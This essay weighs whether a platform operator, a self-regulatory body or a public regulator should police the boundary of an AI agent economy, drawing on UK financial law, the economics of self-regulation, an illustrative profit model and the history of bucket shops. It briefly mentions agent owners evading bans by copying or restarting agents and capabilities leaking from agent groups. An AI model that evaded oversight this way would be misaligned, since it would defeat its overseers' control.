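# Who should police the boundary of an AI agent economy: the company that runs it or a public regulator?

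## What an economic perimeter is and who can police it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or a firm without step-by-step supervision. Some tasks involve spending, such as renting computing time, buying a dataset or hiring another agent for part of a job. When many agents trade with one another in linked digital markets, the result is an agent economy. Its designers can connect it closely to the ordinary economy of wages, shops and banks, or keep it partly separate in the hope that a crash or a fraud among agents will do less damage to everyone else. Keeping it separate requires rules about what may cross the boundary and someone to enforce them. The obvious candidates are the company that runs the market, which acts through the contract its users accept, and a public financial supervisor, which acts under a statute.

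The boundary of an AI agent economy is an economic perimeter, the line that separates activity under one set of economic rules from activity outside it. Finance has many such lines, including a simple one around deposit-taking. In the United Kingdom, a business that takes deposits and lends them out needs a licence, which British law calls authorisation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of British financial firms. Its handbook section *PERG 2.7 Activities* explains that accepting a deposit is a regulated activity if the recipient lends the money to others, or finances any other part of its business wholly or to a material extent from the deposit or the interest on it. So the same £1,000 can fall on either side of the line, depending on what the recipient does with it.

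An agent market can have a perimeter too. Suppose a company, the operator, runs a platform where agents sell one another data, translations and computing time for credits. Its terms of service are a contract that every user accepts when opening an account. Under those terms, agents may spend credits only on the platform, and owners may exchange them for money only at the operator's own exchange desk, up to a daily limit. Now suppose agent A sends agent B 10,000 credits and receives nothing on the platform in return, while B's owner sends A's owner $80 by bank transfer. This is a leak, which means that value has crossed the perimeter in a way its rules forbid or do not cover. Sealing the perimeter means stopping value from crossing except through the permitted exits. The operator can see the credits move and can close both accounts, but it cannot see the bank transfer and has no contract with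 the bank.

### The sandbox economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced the current vocabulary for such markets. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another, and describes each one by its origin and its boundary. A sandbox economy is intentional if someone builds it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and emergent if it develops as people adopt agents. Its boundary is more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside the sandbox can affect the outside, and vice versa.

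A fully permeable, emergent sandbox is hardly a sandbox, since, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, it amounts to agents taking part in the existing human economy. They expect something close to this by default, a vast and probably permeable agent economy that nobody planned. Their main worry is contagion. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse faster than people could react. A similar crash among agents could spill over into the real economy if the boundary were loose enough. One of their remedies is a special currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. The platform credits above are a small version of that idea.

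Two of their claims bear on enforcement. One is that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Agents have to deal with people and traditional businesses, who want payment in ordinary money, so value must be able to get in and out somewhere. The enforcer therefore has to let useful crossings through and catch harmful ones, which is harder than blocking everything because the two may look alike. Three months later, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) called this difficulty the leakage problem. They argue that the market has economic value because it can affect the world, yet every channel through which it does so is also a possible route for harm. They focus less on money than on dangerous capabilities escaping from a group of agents, but a payment channel poses the same problem.

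The other claim is that permeability is a collective property. It results from human choices, but no single actor controls it, and changing it means solving a collective action problem. This seems to conflict slightly with the same paper's description of permeability as a "controllable design variable", but the two are consistent if one distinguishes a single market from the economy of linked markets. A company controls the credits on its own servers but not what other companies allow. If nine platforms forbid cashing out and a tenth permits it, an owner can have an agent give away credits on one of the nine, take payment on the tenth, and cash out there. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the insulation also depends on how much of all economic activity runs through the sandbox. If a market that carried a third of a country's trade failed, it would disrupt the country's economy however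 carefully somebody controlled transfers out of the market.

This collective action problem arguably gives some support to a public enforcer, since common authorities exist to solve such problems, but a national supervisor is also a single actor whose authority ends at the border. It cannot reach agents on a foreign platform, just as the other nine platforms cannot reach the tenth.

Tomašev and colleagues describe how enforcement could work but leave mostly open who should do it. Automated overseers would watch the market in real time, a second layer of automated adjudicators could freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts would take the hardest cases. Regulators would be able to sanction bad actors and revoke their credentials, and the law might even ban transactions with unregistered agents. They do not say who would run the overseers, employ the experts or pay for any of it. In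 the later paper, Tomašev and colleagues still do not name the enforcer, but they add several independent bodies with power to investigate and intervene, and they consider "regulatory markets", in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to certify compliance. They also concede that the scheme needs some centralised enforcement, and that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture it.

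*AgentCity* (2026) instead proposes an architecture intended to enforce the rules itself. Human owners write founding rules that agents cannot change and anyone can audit, and a tamper-evident ledger records every economically significant action. This may work well for activity on the ledger, but the $80 bank transfer happens outside it, so someone with authority over the people involved still has to find the transfer and decide what to do.

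A sandbox economy is easy to confuse with a regulatory sandbox. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets firms test a new product on a limited scale under its supervision. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such trials for agent economies, for example in running a university campus's energy grid or a city's fleet of delivery vehicles. A sandbox economy is the market itself, which may be enormous and may have no regulator.

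### Three kinds of enforcer

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an intermediate form between the operator and the public supervisor. It is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. In US securities law, it does so under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The standard example is FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. The SRO column below relies largely on the description of FINRA in *Remarks*, a speech by its chief executive (Cook, 2017). The public column uses the FCA as its example. The operator column shows what a contract provides without any statute adding to it.

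| Power | Operator | Public supervisor | SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | Account holders | Anyone who carries on a listed activity in the country | Member firms and their staff |
| Access to records | Everything on its own systems, little beyond them | Records it can demand by law, within its remit | Members' records |
| Penalties | Blocking, suspension, closure of accounts | Loss of licence; through the courts, prison, fines and repayment | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
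| Speed | Immediate, if automated | Often years for a contested case | Routine examinations at least every four years; cases in between |
| Appeal | Whatever the terms offer | Tribunals and courts | The SEC, then the federal courts |
| Duty to publish | None | Public register, annual report | Public rule proposals and disciplinary records |
| Who pays | The operator, from its revenue | Licensed firms, through annual fees | Member firms |

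The first row matters most because it determines which leaks an enforcer can act against. A contract binds only the people who accept it. If an outside website starts buying and selling the platform's credits, the operator can close the accounts of users who trade there, but the website never agreed to the terms of service and so cannot breach them. The operator might sue the website on some other ground, but it would then be relying on the state's law and courts. An SRO has a similar limit because it disciplines only its members, but it can also control who enters the industry. According to Cook, newcomers to the brokerage industry need FINRA's approval before they start.

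A statute can bind people who have not agreed to it. Section 19 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 says that "No person may carry on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom" unless they are authorised or exempt. Breach is a crime, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to the FCA's *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities*. Agreements made in breach of the prohibition may also be unenforceable, according to the official notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, so an unlicensed lender may be unable to collect its debts even if it is never prosecuted.

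British courts do apply this to outsiders. The FCA's *Man jailed for running illegal sale-and-rent-back scheme targeting struggling homeowners* reports a sentence of two and a half years for Rajinder Gill, who had no authorisation for his scheme. MoneyAge's *FCA secures restitution order against illegal deposit takers* describes an interim order for just over £676,000 against five of seven defendants, with one company's share capped at £137,000 because it had taken part only briefly. Penalties can also be lighter. Ellis's *Investment scheme fraudster receives two-year suspended sentence* covers a man who avoided immediate prison after promoting an unlicensed deposit scheme, mostly to his wider family and associates. These cases show that the law can reach a person with no contract and no licence, but because they are all cases the regulator found and won, they don't show how many such people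 it misses.

They also take a long time. In a case described by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an FCA employee reportedly warned a Mr Pugh in January 2020 to stop trading without authorisation. He pleaded guilty to the unlicensed activity at the start of his trial, and a court convicted him of conspiracy to defraud in August 2025, more than five and a half years after the warning. His sentence of seven and a half years is well above the section 19 maximum, so most of it must reflect the fraud. One case doesn't establish an average, but a delay that long is worrying when agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

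Moving the perimeter can take longer than enforcing it. The FCA first warned publicly about the gap around cryptoassets in June 2019, according to its perimeter report of March 2026. The new rules start more than eight years later, on 25 October 2027, according to the law firm BCLP. The FCA cannot speed this up by itself, because Government and Parliament decide what falls inside its perimeter, and they sometimes decline to act. The FCA has long supported regulating the consultants who advise pension funds and other large investors, but in May 2025 the Government dropped its plan to legislate. An operator can rewrite its terms of service in an afternoon to cover almost any conduct it chooses, though the terms bind few people. A statute applies to everyone, but only for the activities it lists, which may not include swapping agent credits for cash.

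Speed also does the operator little good if the person it shuts out comes straight back. The FCA complains that fraudsters on social media evade blocks too easily by moving to new accounts. The FCA is a regulator that wants these companies to do more, and its complaint concerns scams rather than markets, but the weakness would be worse with agents. As Tomašev and colleagues note in the later paper, owners can delete an agent and start it again, copy it, or have it act through proxies. They propose tying each agent's cryptographic identity to its owner's verified legal identity before the agent may enter the market. A ban could then follow the owner, but only as far as the same register extends, which brings back the problem of the tenth platform.

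Publishing records helps to police a perimeter. The FCA's Firm Checker tells the public whether a firm is authorised, and the FCA estimates that people have used it more than 1.9 million times since January 2025. FINRA's BrokerCheck shows the regulatory history of American brokers. But an operator that bans a dishonest agent has no general duty to tell anyone, so another platform may admit the same agent the next day.

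Access to records is fairly even between the operator and the public supervisor. The operator has the best view of its own market but almost none of anything else, while the supervisor can see across many firms, but only where the law allows. The FCA says that it generally has no visibility of firms that use an exemption to serve British customers from abroad. For another group, which includes some lenders and safe-custody providers, it can check only compliance with the rules against money laundering. An SRO is closer to the firms it oversees. Cook, describing his own organisation, argues that it can oversee firms' daily operations in a way that would be impractical for government, and that it can punish sharp practice that falls short of fraud. But a private body that exists by agreement can close. The FCA records that Britain's Lending Standards Board, a self-regulatory body for lenders,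 itself identified the gap that its closure would leave in the oversight of unregulated lending to small firms.

Industry money funds both FINRA and the FCA, so funding doesn't separate private enforcers from public ones. An FCA notice, for example, gives the date by which firms must apply to give up their authorisation if they want to avoid the next annual fee. Whether an enforcer makes money from the activity it is supposed to stop matters more. Cook draws roughly this distinction among SROs. A for-profit exchange may have commercial interests at stake when it regulates its members, while the usual worry about FINRA, a non-profit body, is that the industry has too much control over it.

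### Four questions for every case

The important differences between enforcers are who wrote the rule, whom it can reach, what the enforcer earns from the activity, and who checks the enforcer.

For deposit-taking in Britain, the answers are fairly clear. Parliament wrote the ban on taking deposits without a licence, and it applies to anyone who does so in the country. The FCA collects fees from authorised firms and none from unlicensed schemes, so it loses no income by closing one down. Courts decide the criminal cases, and a minister discusses the perimeter with the FCA's chief executive once a year. HM Treasury (2026), the British finance ministry, published the record of their fifth such meeting, held that April.

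The operator of the credit platform wrote the rule and can change it, and the rule applies to account holders. Unless the law requires outside oversight, only the operator's own managers and owners check what it does, along with any customers prepared to leave. How a leak affects the operator's income depends on how it charges. If it takes a commission on every transfer of credits, it earns revenue from the suspicious payment from A to B as it would from any other. If it makes its money by selling credits, A is competing with it by selling them to B at a lower price.

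## When an operator gains from sealing its market

For an operator that charges commission, a leak has two opposite effects on revenue. The operator earns no commission on trade that moves off the platform. But owners who know they can turn credits into cash may buy more credits and trade more with them, and much of that extra trade may stay on the platform and earn commission. An operator that cares only about profit will compare the loss with the gain, and will also consider what share of any damage outside the platform it will have to pay for.

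### A model of the operator's choice

A small model makes the comparison exact. It is purely an illustration, with invented numbers, and it describes no actual market.

Let ℓ be the share of trade that leaks, from 0 in a fully sealed market to 1. Total trade in the market's credits is V(1 + aℓ), where V is the trade in a fully sealed market and a measures how far convertibility raises demand. With a = 0.5, for example, letting 10% of trade leak raises the total by 5%. The operator collects a fee f on the share that stays. The leak does harm worth Dℓ to people outside, and the operator ends up paying a fraction p of that harm through damages, fines or lost customers. Its profit is

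fV(1 + aℓ)(1 − ℓ) − pDℓ

Now start from a sealed market and let a tiny share ℓ leak. The operator loses about fVℓ in fees, gains about fVaℓ from the extra trade, and pays pDℓ for the harm. So it does best to seal fully when

fV(a − 1) ≤ pD

If a small amount of leakage doesn't benefit the operator, a larger amount won't either, because each increase is worth less to the operator than the last.

Suppose V is $100m a year, f is 10% and D is $60m. A sealed market then earns the operator $10m. If a = 0.5, the left side of the condition is negative and the operator seals the market unprompted, even if it pays for none of the harm. If a = 3, the left side is $20m, and the operator seals only if p is at least 1/3.

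At p = 0.1, the operator prefers to let about 23% of trade leak. Total trade grows to $170m, and about $130m of it stays in the market and pays the fee. This leaves the operator about $1.6m better off than full sealing would. The leak causes $14m of harm. The operator pays $1.4m of that, and other people bear the rest.

Sealing also costs money because someone has to monitor transfers and hear appeals. If full sealing costs $4m, and the cost falls in proportion to the share that leaks, the threshold for p rises from 1/3 to 0.4. The table shows the operator's best choice in several cases.

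| Demand effect (a) | Share of harm paid (p) | Cost of full sealing | Share that leaks | Operator's profit | Harm outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None | 0% | $10.0m | None |
| 3 | 0 | None | 33% | $13.3m | $20m |
| 3 | 0.1 | None | 23% | $11.6m | $14m |
| 3 | 1/3 or more | None | 0% | $10.0m | None |
| 3 | 0.1 | $4m | 30% | $8.7m | $18m |
| 3 | 0.4 or more | $4m | 0% | $6.0m | None |

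The operator in the second row pays for none of the harm, yet it still stops two-thirds of trade from leaking because it earns no fee on leaked trade. It could show a journalist or a regulator plenty of banned accounts. Visible enforcement is therefore weak evidence that an operator wants to seal its market.

The value of a is hard to know before a market opens. It is probably low for computing time that an agent buys to use, and higher for things that people buy partly to resell, such as the game items that users of Valve's Steam platform sell on outside websites. With a = 3, halving the fee to 5% lowers the threshold for p from 1/3 to 1/6, because the operator earns less from each extra dollar of trade.

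The model leaves out a good deal and counts only the operator's profit. A fully sealed market isn't always best for everyone. In the 23% case, trade rises by $70m and outsiders suffer $14m of harm. If each extra dollar of trade is worth more than 20 cents to the traders and the operator together, the leak does more good than harm, but the operator doesn't make this calculation.

### Sealing out useful trade

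An operator can also err by sealing its market too tightly. Suppose again that a = 0.5, but that the crossings do no harm and give outsiders data or services they couldn't otherwise buy. Suppose this benefit would be worth $30m if all trade crossed, and proportionally less if only some did. Letting a tenth of trade cross would cost the operator about $0.55m and give outsiders $3m. The operator still seals its market because it receives none of the $3m.

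In principle, the outsiders could pay the operator to open its market. But opening it would benefit all of them, including those who contributed nothing, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Pirrong (1995), in *The Efficient Scope of Private Transactions-Cost-Reducing Institutions*, found this problem in the history of commodity exchanges, where traders buy and sell goods such as grain and cotton. Private rules worked well when the gains were spread fairly evenly. At the Liverpool cotton exchange, for example, panels of knowledgeable traders settled disputes over quality, and a committee of nine heard appeals. Any trader might be the buyer in one dispute and the seller in the next, so everyone had a similar interest in a fair procedure.

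In the late 1860s the Chicago Board of Trade tried to regularise the grading, inspection and weighing of grain. According to Pirrong, the reform would clearly have made the trade more efficient, but warehouse owners would have lost the advantage of knowing more than anyone else about the grain they stored. The exchange needed their cooperation and could not arrange to compensate them. Brokers and shippers, with help from farming interests, eventually went to the Illinois legislature, which regulated the warehouses. A platform company has an easier task in one respect, since it can change its terms without asking its traders. But it still has to keep its largest traders, so a boundary rule that costs them a lot may fail for much the same reason.

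An operator can avoid some of this difficulty by opening an exit from its market and charging a fee to use it. It will then favour the crossings it can charge for, which may not be the safe ones.

AI agents already raise this problem on ordinary platforms. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) considers a person who authorises an agent to search, book or buy through their existing account. The platform may have good reasons to block the agent, such as fraud, privacy or overloaded servers, but it may also want to protect its advertising income, and the same technical block can serve either purpose. If the platform has complete discretion, it can wait until the user and the agent's developer have spent money adapting to its systems, and then shut them out or demand a share. Users and developers who expect this will invest less. Giving users an unconditional right to send agents creates a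 different problem, because the developer doesn't bear all the risks that its agent creates for others.

Zhang and Xu propose certification as a middle course. The platform would have to admit an agent that met verifiable standards, such as clear authorisation by the user and records that others can audit, but could refuse one that didn't. In their simulations, this reduces the losses from both extremes. They chose the numbers for illustration and didn't estimate them from any real dispute, so the result shows only that certification can do better than either extreme if someone can check the standards reliably.

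Still, some exclusion that looks selfish may be defensible. Mahoney, a law professor at Virginia, argues in an earlier paper that many exchange rules that seem to restrict competition may prevent outsiders from using the exchange's prices and other assets without paying for them. If exchanges couldn't prevent this, fewer people would build them. An exchange can defend a ban on trading its listed shares elsewhere on the same grounds, and a platform could defend its boundary this way too. Whether the defence succeeds depends on how much the operator spends on the assets it is protecting.

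### Why self-regulators investigate too little

The economic theory of self-regulation is mostly about brokers who cheat their customers, which is a different offence from moving value across a boundary. It is still useful here because it covers cases where the body that decides how closely to investigate also has an interest in the result.

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, suppose that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) sets the penalties for fraud and the probability of investigating it, and aims to make its members as well off as possible. They show that the SRO investigates less often than customers would choose, which gives brokers substantial market power even though they compete for every customer.

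Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, explain the mechanism and test part of it in an experiment. A client gives a broker money to invest and cannot directly see how the investment turned out. In their model, a good result is worth 200 and a bad one 20, so a broker who falsely reports a bad result can keep 180. To keep the broker honest, the client can rely on punishment or promise a share of any good result. Punishment is cheaper for the client, but it works only if someone investigates often enough. When the self-regulatory organization (SRO) rarely investigates, clients have to offer brokers a large share instead. The only restraint on the SRO is that clients with good alternatives will take their money elsewhere.

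The outcome changes if a government can investigate too. The theory assumes that the government acts after seeing what the SRO has done, and that its investigations cost more because it has less information. Clients pay for the investigations, so expensive ones drive some clients away, which hurts brokers. The SRO therefore does better to investigate as often as the government would have on its own, so that the government has no reason to investigate further.

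In the main version of the experiment, the SRO can investigate 0%, 32% or 67% of reports of bad results. Without a government, its payoffs are 10, 17 and 11, so it chooses 32%. When there is a government, the government responds to that choice by investigating another 32%, and the SRO's payoff drops to 10. If the SRO investigates nothing, the government investigates 67% and the SRO gets 8. If the SRO chooses 67%, the government investigates nothing and the SRO gets 11, the most it can get when there is a government.

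Van Koten and Ortmann report that their subjects' behaviour supported the theory. The test was narrow, since subjects played only the SRO and the government, and the design assumed that brokers and clients would respond exactly as the theory predicts. The threat doesn't always produce strict self-regulation. In two of the eight sets of numbers they calculated, the SRO's best choice is to stay at the lower rate and let the government add its own investigations. That may partly be because only three rates were available.

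This is some of the best support for combining private and public enforcement, because a supervisor might get strict policing without doing much of it itself. But the threat has to be credible. In the theory, the government would investigate more than the SRO if each acted alone. A supervisor with no legal power over agent credits would investigate nothing, so its threat would not be credible. Legislatures can take years to grant that power, as happened with cryptoassets in Britain, and an operator could earn a lot in the meantime.

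An SRO in this theory works for the brokers, whereas a platform usually works for its shareholders. Regulators feared that profit-seeking exchanges would save money on enforcement after demutualization, the conversion of an exchange from a company owned by its members into one owned by shareholders. In *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges*, Reiffen and Robe (2008) find the reverse in many circumstances. A member-owned exchange wants its brokers to earn well, so it prefers arrangements that reward them for honesty. Shareholders care less about brokers' incomes, so their exchange investigates more and relies on punishment.

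The result depends on customers who foresee the cheating and can trade elsewhere. It also covers only the rules on how brokers handle customers' orders; Reiffen and Robe set aside other rules, including bans on price manipulation. So it gives some reason to expect a platform to protect its own users from one another, but much less reason to expect it to protect outsiders, who have no business with it to withdraw.

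### Reputation as a substitute for supervision

According to the reputation argument, an operator will police its market well because customers will leave if it doesn't. In the model, lost customers raise p until no fine is necessary. Mahoney (2003) develops this argument for stock exchanges in *Public and Private Rule Making in Securities Markets*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Exchanges and their brokers earn money when investors trade, so an exchange should adopt any rule that is worth more to investors than it costs. He thinks conversion to shareholder ownership strengthens this incentive.

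One objection is that a large company can threaten to move its listing to a rival exchange if its current one punishes it. Mahoney replies, following Daniel Fischel and Sanford Grossman, that investors can move too. An exchange that keeps a dishonest company by going easy on it will lose more than it gains, because investors will be reluctant to trade there. Only a few sophisticated investors have to notice the problem, because the price will fall when they sell and everyone else will learn from it.

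This reply is fairly strong for shares but weaker for agent credits. A listed share has a public price, which falls when informed investors become worried. If an operator fixes the price of its credits at its own exchange desk, there is no such signal. If the harm falls on people outside the market, they have no credits to sell. The leak might even raise the price of credits, since owners value being able to cash out.

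Mahoney recognises that harm to third parties is a problem for his argument, but he answers that the harm from company disclosure is small. Every business has some effects on strangers. His scale runs from a cereal maker whose product improves a customer's mood to a factory that dumps toxic waste upstream from a town, and he places disclosure close enough to the cereal maker for private rules to work. Even if he is right about disclosure, his argument does little to support private rules for an economic perimeter, which is only worth having if the harm to outsiders could be large.

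Customers' losses don't always hurt the operator either. *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges* (Pirrong 1995) shows this for market manipulation, whose classic form is the squeeze. A trader buys more contracts for delivery than sellers can cheaply fulfil, then insists on delivery. In an example from *Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act* (Pirrong 1994), the normal price is $8 a unit, but bringing in one more unit would cost sellers $10. Sellers will pay up to $10 to escape the obligation, so the manipulator makes $2 a unit.

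An exchange focused on trading volume has little reason to stop manipulation that hurts its users, because many of them would keep trading there anyway. Pirrong looked at ten exchanges in the years before laws banned manipulation and found that they took few, if any, measures against it.

Historical evidence also supports Mahoney. Before the SEC existed, companies listed on exchanges disclosed more than companies whose shares traded elsewhere, and those on more prestigious exchanges disclosed more still. The two findings are compatible because better disclosure attracts investors who would otherwise stay away, so the exchange earns something from it, whereas the victims of a squeeze mostly keep trading. Reputation seems to work where the harm drives away paying customers, and we can infer little from an operator's record on such harms about how it handles others.

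Leaving may also be harder than the argument assumes. Traders prefer to trade where others already do, and an article from the Cato Institute argues that this protects established exchanges from new rivals and lets them keep inefficient rules. But where traders can easily move to another venue, tough enforcement can drive business away from an exchange, and exclusion is a weak punishment, as a *Cornell Law Review* article by Yadav points out.

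AI agents could strengthen both effects. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to compare thousands of options and read every review at very little cost. Such agents could quickly leave a dishonest platform, or find the one with the loosest controls on exit if their owners want that.

Private policing can replace discipline that customers would otherwise impose themselves. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, compare reputational penalties with investigations, which cost money but punish only people found to have cheated. The threat of investigation by a self-regulatory organization can make its members better off and their customers worse off, because it replaces reputational penalties. An operator that announces it has a compliance team could have a similar effect if the announcement persuades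 users to stop checking for themselves.

### Public regulators have incentives too

None of this shows that a public supervisor would do better. Mahoney argues that elected officials get little credit when markets do well and much blame when they crash. He cites legal historian Stuart Banner's observation that every important securities statute in England and the United States followed a crash. Legislators therefore tend to write rules just when the public is least willing to tolerate risk. This suggests that a public supervisor would neglect an economic perimeter while the market grows, then seal it too tightly after a disaster, since useful crossings that never happen don't make the news.

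Industries can also turn the rules to their own advantage. In the early twentieth century, many American states required companies to get an official's permission before selling securities to the public. Mahoney reports evidence that banks lobbied to shape these laws because they feared losing deposits to securities salesmen. He says established investment banks also supported the Securities Act of 1933 because it slowed down newer firms that sold securities faster. Payment companies could plausibly ask for a strict licence for agent credits for similar reasons.

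Capture can affect enforcement as well as rules. Keaveny (2005), in *In Defense of Market Self-Regulation*, recalls that Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, accused the SEC of being too close to the securities industry, slow to uncover abuses and soft on offenders. But Spitzer was a public enforcer himself, so the episode also shows one public body putting pressure on another. A platform's compliance department rarely has a rival with power over the same market.

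Budgets create another distortion, because an agency can get more money after a failure, while an operator can lose customers. The magazine Regulation (2003) complained that Washington usually answers failed regulation with more regulation, and that Congress responds to each crisis with more money. This doesn't mean agency staff want failures, and a bigger budget may be the right response if the agency was already understaffed.

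Mahoney scored the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, as "Market 0, Regulators 0". He is right that a failure of private enforcement doesn't by itself justify public enforcement. But he concedes that the state is better at investigating and punishing, since it can compel people to hand over evidence. He also points out that the threat of expulsion doesn't deter a company close to bankruptcy from hiding the fact, because the worst the exchange can do is delist shares that will soon be worthless. An owner who plans to cash out and abandon an agent's account is in much the same position.

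He proposes that exchanges write most of the rules and the SEC enforce them. For an economic perimeter, letting the operator write the rules is hard to accept. The operator would decide which crossings to forbid, and where a is high, its choice would reflect the fees it earns more than the harm outside the perimeter.

The state could also leave daily policing to the operator and make it pay for more of the harm, which raises p. Pirrong prefers penalties after the event to preventive rules when the offence is easy to detect, the offender can afford to pay, the offender knows it is committing an offence, and trials are cheap. A disposable agent and its anonymous owner may fail most of these tests. A large operator can at least afford to pay, and probably knows when it is committing an offence.

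The charge has to allow for leaks that nobody finds. If a supervisor traces only a quarter of the harm back to the operator and charges exactly that amount, then p = 0.25, which is below the threshold of 1/3. The supervisor would have to charge a third more than the harm it traces, or 60% more if full sealing costs $4m. Even a higher charge fails with a small operator. A company with $5m of assets cannot pay for more than a twelfth of a $60m crash, whatever a court orders, so a supervisor would need to act before the market opens, for example by requiring the company to hold more capital or buy insurance.

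## Exchanges that sealed their markets to protect their members' income

Under the model above, an operator seals its market voluntarily if leaks bring in little extra trade. The Chicago Board of Trade and the New York Stock Exchange behaved much like this for decades. Their members earned their living by trading on the exchange floor, so they lost money when business went elsewhere. The Chicago Board tried to stop outsiders from using its prices, and the New York exchange barred its members from trading listed shares elsewhere. Both worked hard to stop leaks, but their contracts bound only members and a few suppliers, so they needed courts or regulators to restrain anyone else.

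### Bucket shops and the Chicago ticker

A bucket shop let customers bet on the prices of shares or grain without anyone buying or selling them. Suppose wheat stands at 80 cents a bushel in Chicago. A customer puts down $10 and "buys" 1,000 bushels from the shop, which sends no order to Chicago. If the price rises by a cent, the shop owes him $10. If it falls by a cent, the shop keeps his deposit and the bet is over. Unlike a broker, who acts for the customer, the shop lost whatever he won.

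Bucket shops depended on the ticker, a cheap printing telegraph that sent out prices from the exchange floor as they changed. *Where the Common People Could Speculate* (Hochfelder, 2006) describes how tickers spread from brokers' offices to hotels, saloons and cigar stores. Telegraph companies leased them to bucket shops on the same terms as to brokers. The shops attracted people who couldn't afford a broker's fees, high deposits and large minimum trades.

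The damage to members probably shows in the price of a seat, the membership a trader needed to work on the floor. By 1889 a seat on the Chicago Board had fallen from $2,500 to $800, and one on the New York Stock Exchange from $34,000 to $18,000. Hochfelder's *Partners in Crime*, a paper on the telegraph companies' role in the affair, attributes the fall to competition from bucket shops. This is hard to prove, since anything that reduced trading would also have lowered the value of a seat, but brokers at the time did complain about the shops and press the exchanges to act.

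The Board couldn't keep its prices secret, because grain dealers might then have turned to prices from New York or St Louis, and Chicago would no longer have set the national price. It wanted to supply prices to the brokers who brought it orders, but not to the bucket shops that took orders away. In 1880 it asked the telegraph companies to stop serving bucket shops. Two years later it renegotiated its contracts with the companies and gained the right to refuse any application for its quotations. Under the version that later came before the Supreme Court, a telegraph company sent each application to the Board, which investigated the applicant. Approved applicants then had to sign a contract with both the company and the Board. If everyone kept to the terms, only people who had signed would receive the prices.

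Western Union, which dominated the telegraph business, had little wish to help. Hochfelder reports that one large bucket shop in St Louis was the company's biggest account in the city and paid about half of its tolls there. So the Board depended for enforcement on a company that earned money from the leak. The Board's president, Abner Wright, eventually lost patience and in August 1887 threw two other telegraph companies' instruments out of the building. That December he found unidentified cables in the basement and ordered someone to cut them with an axe, but they turned out to connect the building to the police and fire departments.

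Public law didn't close the bucket shops either. Hochfelder says that nearly every state had outlawed them as gambling dens by the 1880s, yet anti-gambling reformers estimated that there were about 5,000 in 1890, including about 200 in New York and over 100 in Chicago. Reformers had reason to exaggerate, but even a much lower figure would mean the bans had little effect. Bucket shops also kept winning court orders that stopped the Board and Western Union from removing their tickers. Many judges saw little moral or economic difference between a bet in a bucket shop and a trade on the exchange floor.

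### How the Board won control of its prices

The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Board of Trade v. Christie Grain & Stock Co* (1905). The Board wanted an injunction against firms that published its prices without permission. The firms replied that the Board was the greatest of bucket shops. An Illinois statute of 1887 banned places that allowed pretended buying and selling of grain, and at least three-quarters of the transactions in the Board's grain pit ended with no grain delivered. One federal appeals court had accepted the firms' argument and dismissed the Board's case, while another had rejected it and granted the injunction.

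Justice Holmes, writing for the majority, explained why a real sale might involve no delivery. Suppose A sells 5,000 bushels of May wheat to B, who sells the same amount to C, who sells it to D, who sells it back to A. Delivery would only move the wheat in a circle, so the four can get the same result by canceling their contracts and paying one another the differences in price. Holmes concluded that such contracts were binding and that many had a serious purpose, such as protecting a grain exporter against a change in price.

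The Court also held that the Board could protect its prices even if some of the trading behind them was illegal. Holmes compared the quotations to a trade secret. The Board had collected them at its own expense, and it didn't lose its rights by sharing them with many people under contracts that restricted their use. A court could therefore stop strangers from getting the prices by inducing someone to break such a contract. This gave the Board a remedy against firms that had refused to sign anything, which it had been unable to get from Western Union.

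The bucket shops also argued that the Board's contracts with the telegraph companies violated antitrust law by restraining trade. Holmes answered that the Board could have kept its prices secret, so it could also choose whom to tell. Three justices dissented.

The Board had not proved that the defendants ran bucket shops, beyond what their refusal to sign its contracts suggested. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this immaterial, because the Board's right to its prices didn't depend on what the defendants did with them. The Board could therefore use the same right against an honest competitor, which makes it harder to see the case as a victory over gambling. The defendants said that the Board's true purpose was to exclude everyone who didn't deal through its members. The Court declined to decide whether that would be lawful, since nobody had proved such a plan.

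After the ruling, the exchanges spent several years finding and closing bucket shops, partly with the help of anti-gambling laws. By 1915 the shops were gone. It had taken the Board 25 years from its first request to the telegraph companies to win a dependable right against outsiders, and up to ten more to close the shops. Statutes had already banned them, but few officials enforced the ban well. The Board had been willing to pay for enforcement but lacked the legal power, and its campaign succeeded once a court gave it a remedy it could use against outsiders.

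Closing the bucket shops may have done the public some good. Merrill Teague, a journalist who attacked the shops in a magazine series, claimed that their customers lost $100m a year. But the Board's line between speculation and gambling also closely matched its members' interests. Members could speculate without delivering grain, while people who made a similar bet in a saloon counted as gamblers. Once the shops had closed, exchange officials and brokers welcomed small speculators into the market and encouraged them to become responsible investors. The exchanges that Pirrong studied put far less effort into stopping market manipulation.

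### Cutting off an outside dealer

An exchange can also harm outsiders without a court's help, by ordering its members to stop dealing with them. Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas, neither of which belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. They traded "over the counter", which means they dealt directly with other dealers instead of through an exchange. Speed mattered, so one of his firms arranged private telephone lines to ten exchange members. The exchange's rules required it to approve such lines, and it did so temporarily in the summer of 1958.

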